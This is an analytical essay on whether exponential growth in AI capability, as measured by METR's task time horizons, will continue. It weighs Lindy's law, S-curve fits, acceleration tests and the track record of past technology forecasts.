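Caves made the same point with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Gott would win $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age and lose $1,000 if it didn't. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so he could expect to come out $3,000 ahead. He declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Gott replied that the rule works for a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.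 That is fair, but it means anyone applying the rule to a seven-year-old AI trend needs some idea of whether seven years is old for that kind of trend. Past technologies offer some evidence.

Gott also agrees that better information should narrow the forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional two-term limit and the odds of re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, a range that included the 2,795 more days he served.

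Alexander replies that he recommends the law only for "conditions of true ignorance". But hardly anyone is in those conditions. A doubter without a full model of AI progress may still know that investment in data centres can't keep growing at its present pace for decades, and can combine this knowledge with a rough default. If an obstacle has a 20% chance of ending the trend within two years, and the law's 22% covers every other cause, the combined risk is 38%. Knowledge can also lower the estimate. For example, data centres already under construction make it less likely that compute will stop growing next year.

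One proposed obstacle is that language models can't become AGI, so AGI has to wait for a new approach. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers this with Lindy's law again. The transformer was nine years old, so by the law an advance of the same size had a 50% chance of arriving within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander expected it sooner, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. But if the law alone determines both when the new approach arrives and when the seven-year-old trend ends, and the two are independent, the new approach has only a 46% chance of arriving first, so a gap between them is slightly more likely than not.

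### Stock prices

Rising share prices don't reliably follow Lindy's law. Shares that have done well recently tend to keep doing well for some months, but the advantage fades and often reverses over several years. Investors therefore can't rely on beating the market by buying the shares that gained most over the past three years and holding them for another three.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because expectations affect share prices and technology differently. When traders expect a share to rise, they buy it at once, so the gains they expected come immediately instead of later. Expecting AI to improve doesn't reduce later improvement, and is more likely to attract the money that pays for it. Still, stock prices show that the law doesn't apply to everything that has been going up. Using it for AI requires a reason to think AI progress behaves more like the run of a Broadway play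 than like a share price.

### Extrapolation without a cause

The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2009 TED talk that predicting a trend will continue is worthless without an account of what causes it. The account must also be hard to vary, meaning that nobody could change its details and still explain the facts. Without such an account, he said, "you're being told a wizard did it." If you extend a chart of an accelerating car's speed far enough, it shows the car passing the speed of light. Physics rules this out, but you couldn't learn that by studying the chart.

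Deutsch is right that Lindy's law explains nothing. It gives the same 22% for every seven-year-old trend, whether in AI capability or in a sandwich chain's sales, so the figure contains no information about AI. But people who lack an explanation still have to decide, for example, whether to prepare for AGI by 2030, and they need some probability to do that. The law's forecast is modest, since it gives a 42% chance that the trend will end within five years. Deutsch's objection also applies equally to someone who predicts that progress will soon level off but can't say what will cause it. The objection is strongest against confident forecasts in either direction.

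### Reasons to expect an early bend

Lindy's law is probably too generous to exponential trends in the long run. Ord shows that the law weakens over time if the yearly chance of ending is certain to exceed some minimum, and that it disappears if that chance rises exponentially, as human mortality does in old age. Anything that grows exponentially must eventually reach a limit. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's time horizon would go from 27 hours to longer than the age of the universe in under 13 years. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 36% chance of lasting that much longer, which is implausibly high.

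Gregory Lewis drew a similar lesson in an online discussion of extrapolation. He argued that nearly every exponential is really an S-curve, because growth can only double so many times in a finite universe, but that it is hard to predict when the curve will bend. He guessed that the starting assumption should weakly favor an early bend, though it would have many exceptions and sometimes be badly wrong. He thought evidence about what drives a trend usually matters much more than this starting assumption, but he wasn't sure this was true for AI, because the evidence seemed to him so messy.

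A weak lean towards expecting the trend to end doesn't justify confidence that it is about to break. If the lean raised the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 30%, the trend would still have a 70% chance of surviving those two years. Forecasts of levelling off have repeatedly come too early, as with solar power, which is a reason to keep the lean small.

### Who has to prove what

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a useful test case. In an online debate about when AGI will arrive, one participant granted that predicting in 1995 that Moore's law would continue was confident, but thought the burden of proof lay more with anyone who said the trend would break. The other replied that people could use physics to estimate roughly when Moore's law would end, because transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms.

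Both points hold, but for different dates. Moore's law was 30 years old in 1995, so Lindy's law would have given it a 75% chance of lasting another ten. The smallest features on a chip were then around 350 nanometres across. Shrinking them to one nanometre, the width of a few atoms, would take about 17 doublings of density, or 34 years. This limit therefore gave no reason to predict that the trend would break by 2000, but anyone who predicted that it would continue until 2060 would have had to explain how density could keep doubling once features were only a few atoms wide.

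For AI, then, anyone whose forecast for a given date is far from the default has to justify the difference. A doubter who is sure that the trend will end within two years has to say what will end it. A proponent who is sure that it will last ten more has just as much to explain, since the law gives a seven-year-old trend only a 41% chance of lasting that long. Someone who merely doubts that AGI will arrive within five years can accept Alexander's default in full, including its 42% chance that the trend ends before then, and add any doubts about how far away AGI is.

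The doubter in the Moore's law debate also asked people who have shortened their timelines to justify the change. Someone who once gave an 80% chance that AGI was more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten, must have seen evidence at least four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. Several years of unexpectedly fast progress might meet that standard. Someone who has gone from 2% to 50% needs evidence 49 times as likely, which is a lot to get from a rising trend. Lindy's law can't supply that evidence, because it concerns only how long the trend will continue, and someone could accept any answer to that while doubting that the trend leads to AGI.

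## Whether the data can show that growth is about to level off

A forecaster who finds Lindy's law too crude can look for signs in the measurements that growth is nearing a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) reported such signs in METR's data. Within months, new models had scored far above the paper's projected curve. The forecast failed largely because nobody can estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part. For the same reason, a straight line on METR's chart is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

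### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

In the formula for an S-curve, $y = L/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$, the exponential term is very large long before the inflection point *t*₀. The 1 beside it then makes almost no difference, so

$$y(t) \approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)} = \left(L\,e^{-kt_0}\right)e^{kt}$$

Early measurements can determine the growth rate *k* and the product in brackets, but they can't separate the ceiling *L* from the date *t*₀, because a higher ceiling and a later inflection cancel out. A ceiling ten times higher gives the same early curve if the inflection comes later by (ln 10)/*k*, the time the quantity takes to grow tenfold. With a doubling time of seven months, that is about 23 months.

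Suppose two S-curves for time horizons both start out doubling every seven months, but one levels off at 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) and the other at 1,000 hours (half a working year). When a pure exponential would reach two hours, the first curve is at 1 hour 58 minutes and the second is about 15 seconds short of two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, put o3 at 121 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 201 minutes, which is too wide to distinguish curves two minutes apart.

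The gap between an S-curve and the exponential it started on widens as the curve rises. When the curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, and its growth rate is 10% lower than at the start. At the inflection point, it has reached 50% of its ceiling, is 50% below the exponential, and has a growth rate 50% lower than at the start. METR's interval for a recent model typically runs from about half the estimate to at least twice the estimate, so a single score isn't enough to reliably detect even the 50% shortfall at the inflection point. Scores for several models reduce the uncertainty, but less than independent measurements would, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

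The data can rule out low ceilings. If a forecaster could be sure that November's figure of 27 hours was no more than 20% below a pure exponential, the ceiling would have to be at least five times as high, or 135 hours, and at the recent pace the inflection would be at least seven months away. But 135 hours is less than a working month, so even a perfectly exponential trend up to November 2026 would be compatible with horizons that level off far below a working year.

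On its measurements page, METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting S-curves. It explains that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences between data sets lead to wildly different ceilings. METR also calls the S-curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But that is evidence only against a low ceiling, since an S-curve with a ceiling far above current levels fits steady growth as well as an exponential does.

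### How much the measured trend can move

To detect a slight bend, a forecaster needs a trend that remains stable when METR changes its methods, as the long-run trend has. The exponential that Kwa and colleagues fitted in March 2025 had an R² of 0.98, meaning that release dates accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. It fitted far better than a straight line through the raw horizons or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

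The trend over shorter periods is less stable. For its January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the scores of 14 models. The doubling time over the whole record hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old scores for the models before GPT-4. But it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The models were the same, so a different choice of tasks can change the measured pace of recent progress by about a fifth, and a real slowdown of that size would be hard to recognise.

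The uncertainty is greatest for the newest models, where a slowdown would first appear. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent horizons by a larger proportion than earlier ones, and some recent scores fell by up to 20%. METR also recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11 hours 59 minutes, using other reasonable choices. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Replacing the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes cut it to nine hours, even though better results should raise a horizon. Those few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

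The same models can show a different pace of progress if a forecaster requires more reliability. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the best 50% horizon doubled about every three and a half months, while the 80% horizon took more than five months to double. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, thought the 80% chart showed a burst of fast progress that ended with o3, followed by a return to the earlier, slower pace. Any slowdown was brief. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, up from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

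Uneven difficulty could also make progress appear to slow when AI is still improving steadily. Its time horizon would rise quickly through the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, then more slowly on longer tasks. Fithian doesn't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but the analysis means that their growth rate can change even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

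Most sources of error shift all the horizons together without changing the doubling time, which is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time so robust. A possible exception is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the understatement would grow with the difficulty of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

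### An inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the horizons and release dates in METR's original data on 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported an inflection far in the future for its own S-curve. Only three of the 15 models came out after the June date, so the evidence that growth had begun to slow was thin. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection, and the best horizons at that time were around 100 minutes, so this curve levels off at about three and a half hours.

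They also proposed a reason why growth might slow. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability, which comes from training on more data with larger networks, and a boost from training it to reason:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\big)$$

Here *d* is the release date, and *b* and *r* are S-curves for base ability and reasoning. For a model that doesn't reason, *r* is zero. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the size of each contribution. The fitted curve for base ability had its inflection on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The curve for reasoning had its inflection on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. On this account, scaling drove exponential growth until it became too expensive, reasoning took over, and growth will stop unless a third advance of similar size follows. The forecast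 stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

In support of the first S-curve, the paper reports its mean squared error on the 15 horizons as 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 minutes and 18 minutes. The comparison looks decisive, but the two curves had different jobs. Ge and colleagues chose their S-curve to minimise the error in the horizons themselves, while METR chose its exponential to minimise the error in their logarithms:

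$$\sum_i \big(h_i - \hat h_i\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \big(\log h_i - \log \hat h_i\big)^2$$

where *h* is a model's measured horizon and *ĥ* is the value on the curve. The first sum depends almost entirely on the latest models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and a curve that put it at one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30 but would add less than 1 to the sum. A curve that put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 140 minutes instead of 162 would be wrong by only 14% and add 484. An S-curve can therefore do very well on the first measure by following the last few models and ignoring the rest. METR's exponential has to match five years of earlier growth too, and was then scored on a measure it wasn't designed to minimise. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two.

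A fairer comparison in the same paper fits the two-part model built from S-curves and a version built from exponentials by the same method. The error was 204 for the S-curve version and 2,875 for the exponential version. But the comparison still measures errors in minutes, so the result again depends almost entirely on the latest models, and it tests both versions on the data used to fit them.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the different fitting methods make the comparison of errors unfair, that they had too little data to test the curves on unseen models, and that data alone can't rule out either future. They call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their own work as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal." Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term. The cautious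 version is right. The abstract's claim holds only if the data favour the S-curve, and the figures in the paper can't establish that they do.

### What the next models scored

The S-curve could already be tested against Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the study and whose score METR published in December. On the original tasks its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the three and a half hours at which the S-curve levels off. But the confidence interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours, so this score alone couldn't refute the curve. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was of METR's usual width, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes around an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

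Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours on the revised tasks, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra. The revision had raised recent models' scores by 11% to 55%, so the S-curve's ceiling might be a little over five hours on the new scale, roughly the bottom of that interval. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. By then, the June 2025 inflection was no longer tenable. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the study first in its list of misidentified sigmoids.

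The two-part model should be judged separately because it predicted rapid growth until the middle of 2026. It followed METR's original trend until July, which implied a horizon of about six hours that month. In the model, reasoning had then just passed its inflection point, so it could at most roughly double the total horizon, to about 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November on a new set of tasks. The two-part forecast therefore looks too low as well, though by a smaller factor and with a change of tasks in between.

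Someone who watched only OpenAI's models in early 2026 would have had better reason to suspect a plateau than Ge and colleagues did. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, released between December and March, all had time horizons of roughly six hours, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11 hours 18 minutes in June. A few flat points in a row could be the start of a real plateau or just the interval between large releases in a noisy exponential trend.

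### Growth as a stack of S-curves

The idea behind the two-part model is more general than its dates. A long exponential can be made up of several S-curves, with each new method taking over as the last one runs out. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple case, in which capability is the product of *n* S-curves whose inflections are evenly spaced:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

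Here *x* is time and *α* is the gap between inflections. Before the first inflection, every factor grows like *e*ˣ, so the product grows like *e*ⁿˣ. Each inflection then takes one factor out of the growth. After *j* of them only *n* − *j* factors are still growing, and the product behaves approximately like

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(n - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

After the last inflection, the product stays between one quarter and 1.

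The paper describes the middle phase as continued exponential growth with a shrinking exponent. With four components, compared with its length before the first inflection, the doubling time is a third longer after the first, twice as long after the second and four times as long after the third. A forecaster would therefore see the trend slow down well before it ended. METR's doubling time has instead shortened, from about seven months to 3.6. The theorem assumes that all the components grow from the beginning, but reasoning didn't. In the two-part formula, reasoning adds nothing until someone invents it, so its arrival can speed up growth.

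A stack produces steady exponential growth only if new methods keep arriving at regular intervals. If each method multiplies the time horizon by eight (three doublings) before its gains run out, a seven-month doubling time requires a new method every 21 months, and the recent pace requires one about every 11 months. If new methods arrived every three years, the horizon would still double once a year on average, but in bursts separated by long flat stretches.

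Some people think new methods do tend to arrive when they are needed. In the online discussion where Gregory Lewis argued for leaning slightly towards an early bend, a writer called Lizka said that when someone points to a rising curve, others often reply that whatever drives it has a limit. They turn out to be right about that driver, but something unexpected replaces it and the curve continues. Lizka cited the researcher Eric Drexler, who calls this the bypass principle. He thinks people overestimate how much an obstacle will hold back progress because they can see the obstacle but mostly haven't yet thought of the ways around it.

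According to Ge and colleagues, many researchers believed that capabilities were levelling off before reasoning models led to a second wave of improvement. Someone who forecast a plateau because of the rising cost of scaling would have been partly right about scaling but wrong about time horizons.

A commenter called titotal replied that the pattern predicts a series of S-curves but not how long the flat stretches between them last. There is no reason why each new method should appear just as the old one fades, and AI has been through "winters", when progress and funding dried up for years. Another participant asked whether the winters had broken any measured trend, since they are hard to find in a chart of computers' strength at chess. Lizka answered titotal with a more modest version of the claim, which was that growth needn't be exactly exponential, but forecasters should give some weight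 to the curve continuing, because accounts of what drives it usually leave something out.

That modest claim is hard to dispute, but titotal's objection still applies to any forecast that gives a date. Progress can stall for decades, as it has with aircraft speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, propellers gave way to jets and then to ramjets, and each generation improved until it reached its limits. The last one reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, a record that still stands, and no government or company had enough reason to pay for a successor. Commercial incentives to find the next method are far stronger in AI, which is a reason to expect shorter gaps, but the time-horizon data show only one clear switch between methods, which isn't enough to estimate how long the gaps will be.

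*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown based on what was driving growth. It attributed the fast growth since 2024 to scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training had started from a small share of developers' compute, so they could increase it very quickly, but probably for not much more than another year. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows little sign of the 2026 slowdown, and the 2027 prediction can't be checked yet. A forecast like this is more useful than a ceiling inferred from the shape of the curve because it gives a reason for the slowdown and a date.

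### Levelling off predicted too early

One of the two other entries in Alexander's hall of fame is the United Nations' projections of birth rates in countries where they are falling. Each new projection had the rates flattening out soon after it was made, but they kept falling at a steady pace. The UN was right that the decline would end, since birth rates can't fall below zero, and Alexander thinks it may have ended in South Korea in 2025.

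The other is solar power. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares actual installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each edition showed yearly installations levelling off or declining, but they grew every year. The agency presents its scenarios as the consequences of particular policies rather than as forecasts, so the comparison is a little harsh. Still, repeated errors in the same direction suggest that something was wrong with the method. A forecaster who postpones the plateau every year without asking why the last one failed to appear is not learning from these errors.

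These cases show that experts can repeatedly predict a plateau too early. They don't show how common that is, because Alexander picked them as striking examples of that mistake. Assuming in the mid-1960s that world population would keep growing at the same rate would have been the opposite mistake. It was growing by about 2% a year, which would have taken it to almost 11 billion by 2025, but it reached only a little over 8 billion. The growth rate had been falling for 60 years, and for most of that time the population had grown in a straight line, by about a billion every 12 years.

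### Tests for acceleration

A forecaster can learn more by checking whether the growth rate has changed than by trying to locate a ceiling, because a past change leaves data from both before and after it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such a change in four measures of capability: METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics results; and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

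The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, meaning constant progress, to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve only to earlier AI models and scored its predictions for those released in the following six months, so that no curve was rewarded for matching the data used to fit it. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. Scoring predictions is a much better test than the one Ge and colleagues could run, because a flexible curve that merely follows the noise tends to predict badly. The researchers also checked whether leaving out any single observation changed which curve came first.

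Three of the four measures had sped up. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact growth rate. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. The data also included only about a year of models from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

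The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up. Its own index rose 20 points in just under 14 months to reach 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's leading model of autumn 2026 scored 166. That is a broadly similar pace, with no obvious plateau or further acceleration.

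None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested was an S-curve, and five could only bend upwards, so the tests were better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. Epoch AI's main result also fits Ge and colleagues' account. Both analyses treat reasoning as a separate technology that arrived in 2024 and made progress faster. Epoch AI drew that technology's later progress as a straight line, while Ge and colleagues drew it as the rising part of an S-curve. The two shapes are nearly the same over the period for which both had data, so the choice between them depends on how much further developers can push the training of reasoning models and what they find to replace it.

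## How well past technology trends have predicted the future

AI's record is too short to show how often a trend like METR's continues, but many older technologies have longer records. Researchers have used these records to test forecasts by extending a trend from a past date and comparing the result with what happened. For technologies that were improving, this method predicted costs well up to about ten years ahead. In a smaller test of performance forecasts, exponential extrapolation did worse than assuming no improvement.

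### Forecasting costs from past dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested a simple forecasting method on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and beer. They took the logarithm of cost, *y*, so that exponential decline becomes a straight line, and treated it as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

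The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The random shock *n*ₜ has a standard deviation of *K*. In this model a bad year does permanent damage. Costs start falling again at the usual rate, but from a higher level, and don't return to the old line. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost, estimates the drift as the average change over the past *m* years, and adds that drift for each of the *τ* years ahead. If the model is right, the average squared error of the forecast is

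$$E[\text{error}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from misjudging the drift, or yearly rate of change. That mistake affects every year of the forecast, so the second term grows faster than the first as the forecast extends further ahead, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

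Farmer and Lafond's main example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 yearly changes, the logarithm of the cost had an average change (drift) of −0.10 a year, with a standard deviation, *K*, of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about 15 cents in 2013 dollars. The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, which implies a chance of just over 1% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. But good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks accumulate faster than the formula assumes. Correcting for this raises the typical error to 1.03 and the chance of a higher cost to about 5%. The corrected 95% range runs from 2 cents to $1.13, and there is about a one in five chance that costs fall less than half as fast as the trend.

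To test the method, Farmer and Lafond estimated each drift from only five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. With the correction, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this. The measured errors include those from trends that broke, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

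Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they examined most closely. In their data, the long-run rate was a better guide than the recent one. For AI, this favours METR's older doubling time of seven months over the recent 3.6 months, unless something lasting changed around 2024. The arrival of reasoning models may well have been such a change, so forecasters have reason to give weight to both rates.

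Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, *K* rose by about 0.76 for each unit of drift. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, with a drift of −0.84 and a *K* of 0.83. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months has a drift of 2.3, nearly three times as fast as DNA sequencing. METR's trend has been unusually smooth so far, but these records give no evidence that a trend this fast stays smooth.

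### Time and cumulative production

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated over time, which they describe as a generalised form of Moore's law. An older rule is Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, compared the two rules on 51 technologies. They wrote Wright's law as

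$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \omega\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

where *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, *ω* is the strength of the effect and *η*ₜ is a random shock. If *x* grows by the same amount *r* every year, costs change by *ωr* a year on average. That is a constant drift, so the two rules make the same forecast.

For most of the 51 technologies, cumulative production grew at a nearly constant rate, partly because a running total smooths out good and bad years. The two rules were therefore almost equally accurate. Wright's law did slightly better, but Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual production figures for the years it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have.

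Extrapolating costs over time and using Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production, give different forecasts when production growth slows. Solar panels became 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. Each doubling took a little over two years, so costs fell by about 11% a year. If annual production then stopped growing and stayed level, extrapolation over time would still predict a 70% fall in costs over ten years. But after growth at that rate, all the panels ever made would equal only about three years of production at the current level, so the next doubling would take about three years, the one after it six, and the one after that twelve. Wright's law therefore predicts that costs would fall by about 42% in ten years, and that progress would keep slowing even without a technical obstacle.

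AI capability has risen while developers have increased their compute roughly exponentially, so a chart of capability against time can't show whether progress depends on compute or on time. If it depends on compute, progress will slow when compute grows more slowly, even if scaling laws continue to hold.

Wright's law links falling costs to cumulative production, but production may not cause the fall. Lower costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell better. Lafond and colleagues cite research on technologies that improved significantly while little production experience accumulated. They treat the link as well established, but not the causal claim. Their data therefore can't show how much a slowdown in production would slow progress.

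### Plateaus and jumps

A technology can keep getting cheaper after its best performance has stopped improving, so the track record of cost forecasts may be a poor guide to forecasts of performance. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested performance forecasts directly in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the best commercial product on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt or storage per square inch. They held back the last five years of each record and compared how well several models predicted them.

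| Forecast | Median error (logarithmic scale) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

Two other S-curve models had errors of 0.28 and 0.31, so all three S-curves also did worse than a forecast of no change. The researchers' own model, "step and wait", was the most accurate. It assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. It estimates the typical wait and jump for each technology, partly from data on the other technologies. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the error to 0.30 for the exponential model and 0.13 for step and wait.

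"No change" did well largely because some of these technologies rarely improve. The model's estimate of the average wait between improvements was almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and 14 years for gas-discharge lamps, so a five-year test would usually contain no improvement in either. For magnetic storage, the estimate was 15 months. The best AI models improve every few months, so AI is much more like magnetic storage than light bulbs. In fibre optics, one of the fastest-improving technologies in the sample, the exponential had a smaller error than step and wait (0.77 against 1.21).

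The test is therefore poor evidence that AI will stop improving for the next five years. It does count against assuming that performance normally grows along a smooth exponential, and equally against expecting a smooth S-curve. Neither conclusion is very firm, because the test covered only 25 technologies and the people running it designed the winning model.

A plateau also doesn't show that a technology has reached its limit. Sood and Tellis, two members of the same team, report that gas-discharge lighting stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which was improving every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Forecasts that extrapolated its early progress would still have been wrong for most of those two decades.

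### Letting the trend fade

Forecasters in business and economics often use a compromise between continuation and no change. They assume that growth will continue but add less in each period than in the one before. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, introduced the standard version, known as the damped trend. For a forecast *h* periods ahead, it is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + \left(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h\right) b_t$$

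Here *ℓ*ₜ is the current level, *b*ₜ is the current growth per period, and *φ* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly growth fades. If *φ* is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If *φ* is 0.9, the next period adds 90% of the current growth, the one after it adds 81%, and so on, so total future growth never exceeds nine times the current growth per period.

Gardner and McKenzie compared damped and straight-line forecasts on 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. One period ahead, the average error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. Eighteen periods ahead, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without. The straight-line forecasts tended to overshoot at long range.

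Gardner and McKenzie's later paper, *Why the damped trend works* (2011), fitted the method to 3,003 series and estimated *φ* from the past data. The best fit had a fading trend in 70% to 84% of the series, depending on how the fitting began. For the annual series, the shares were 57% and 71%.

Damping helps less when a trend is strong and steady. The 1985 study looked separately at 20 yearly series, most with strong trends. The fitted method damped only about a fifth of them and was about as accurate as a straight line. A rival system that damped every trend produced forecasts well below the data when the trend was strong. METR's trend is strong and steady and has recently sped up, so the fitted method would probably damp it little or not at all. The case for damping AI forecasts therefore has to rest on experience with other series.

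Even mild damping makes a large difference to long forecasts. The table applies damping to the logarithm of the time horizon, starting from a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It shows how many months after November 2026 the horizon reaches each threshold. The damping rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| *φ* per 3.6 months | Yearly fall in growth rate | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Century of work (200,000 hours) |
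|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 10 | 28 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 12 | 40 | never |
| 0.8 | 52% | 17 | never | never |

The forecasts in the first three rows are nearly the same for a horizon of one working month and differ by a year and a half for a horizon of one working year. For a horizon of a century of work, they range from under four years to never, because with *φ* at 0.9 the horizon levels off at about 14,000 hours, or seven working years.

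A forecaster who doesn't know how much to damp a trend can combine several forecasts instead of choosing one. *The M4 Competition* reports that in a later contest between forecasting methods, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several forecasts, mostly statistical ones. It is therefore reasonable to give some weight to the trend continuing and some to it fading.

### Which version of Moore's law continued

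Whether Moore's law held for decades depends on which quantity people mean by it, though they often cite it as proof that an exponential trend can last that long.

Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. A popular version of the law uses 18 months. Over ten years, the number would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year, 32-fold if it doubled every two years, and 100-fold if it doubled every 18 months. Sood and colleagues quote Moore as remarking in the 1990s that the law had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If people use the name only for trends that still form a straight line, no trend that slows down will count as a failure of Moore's law.

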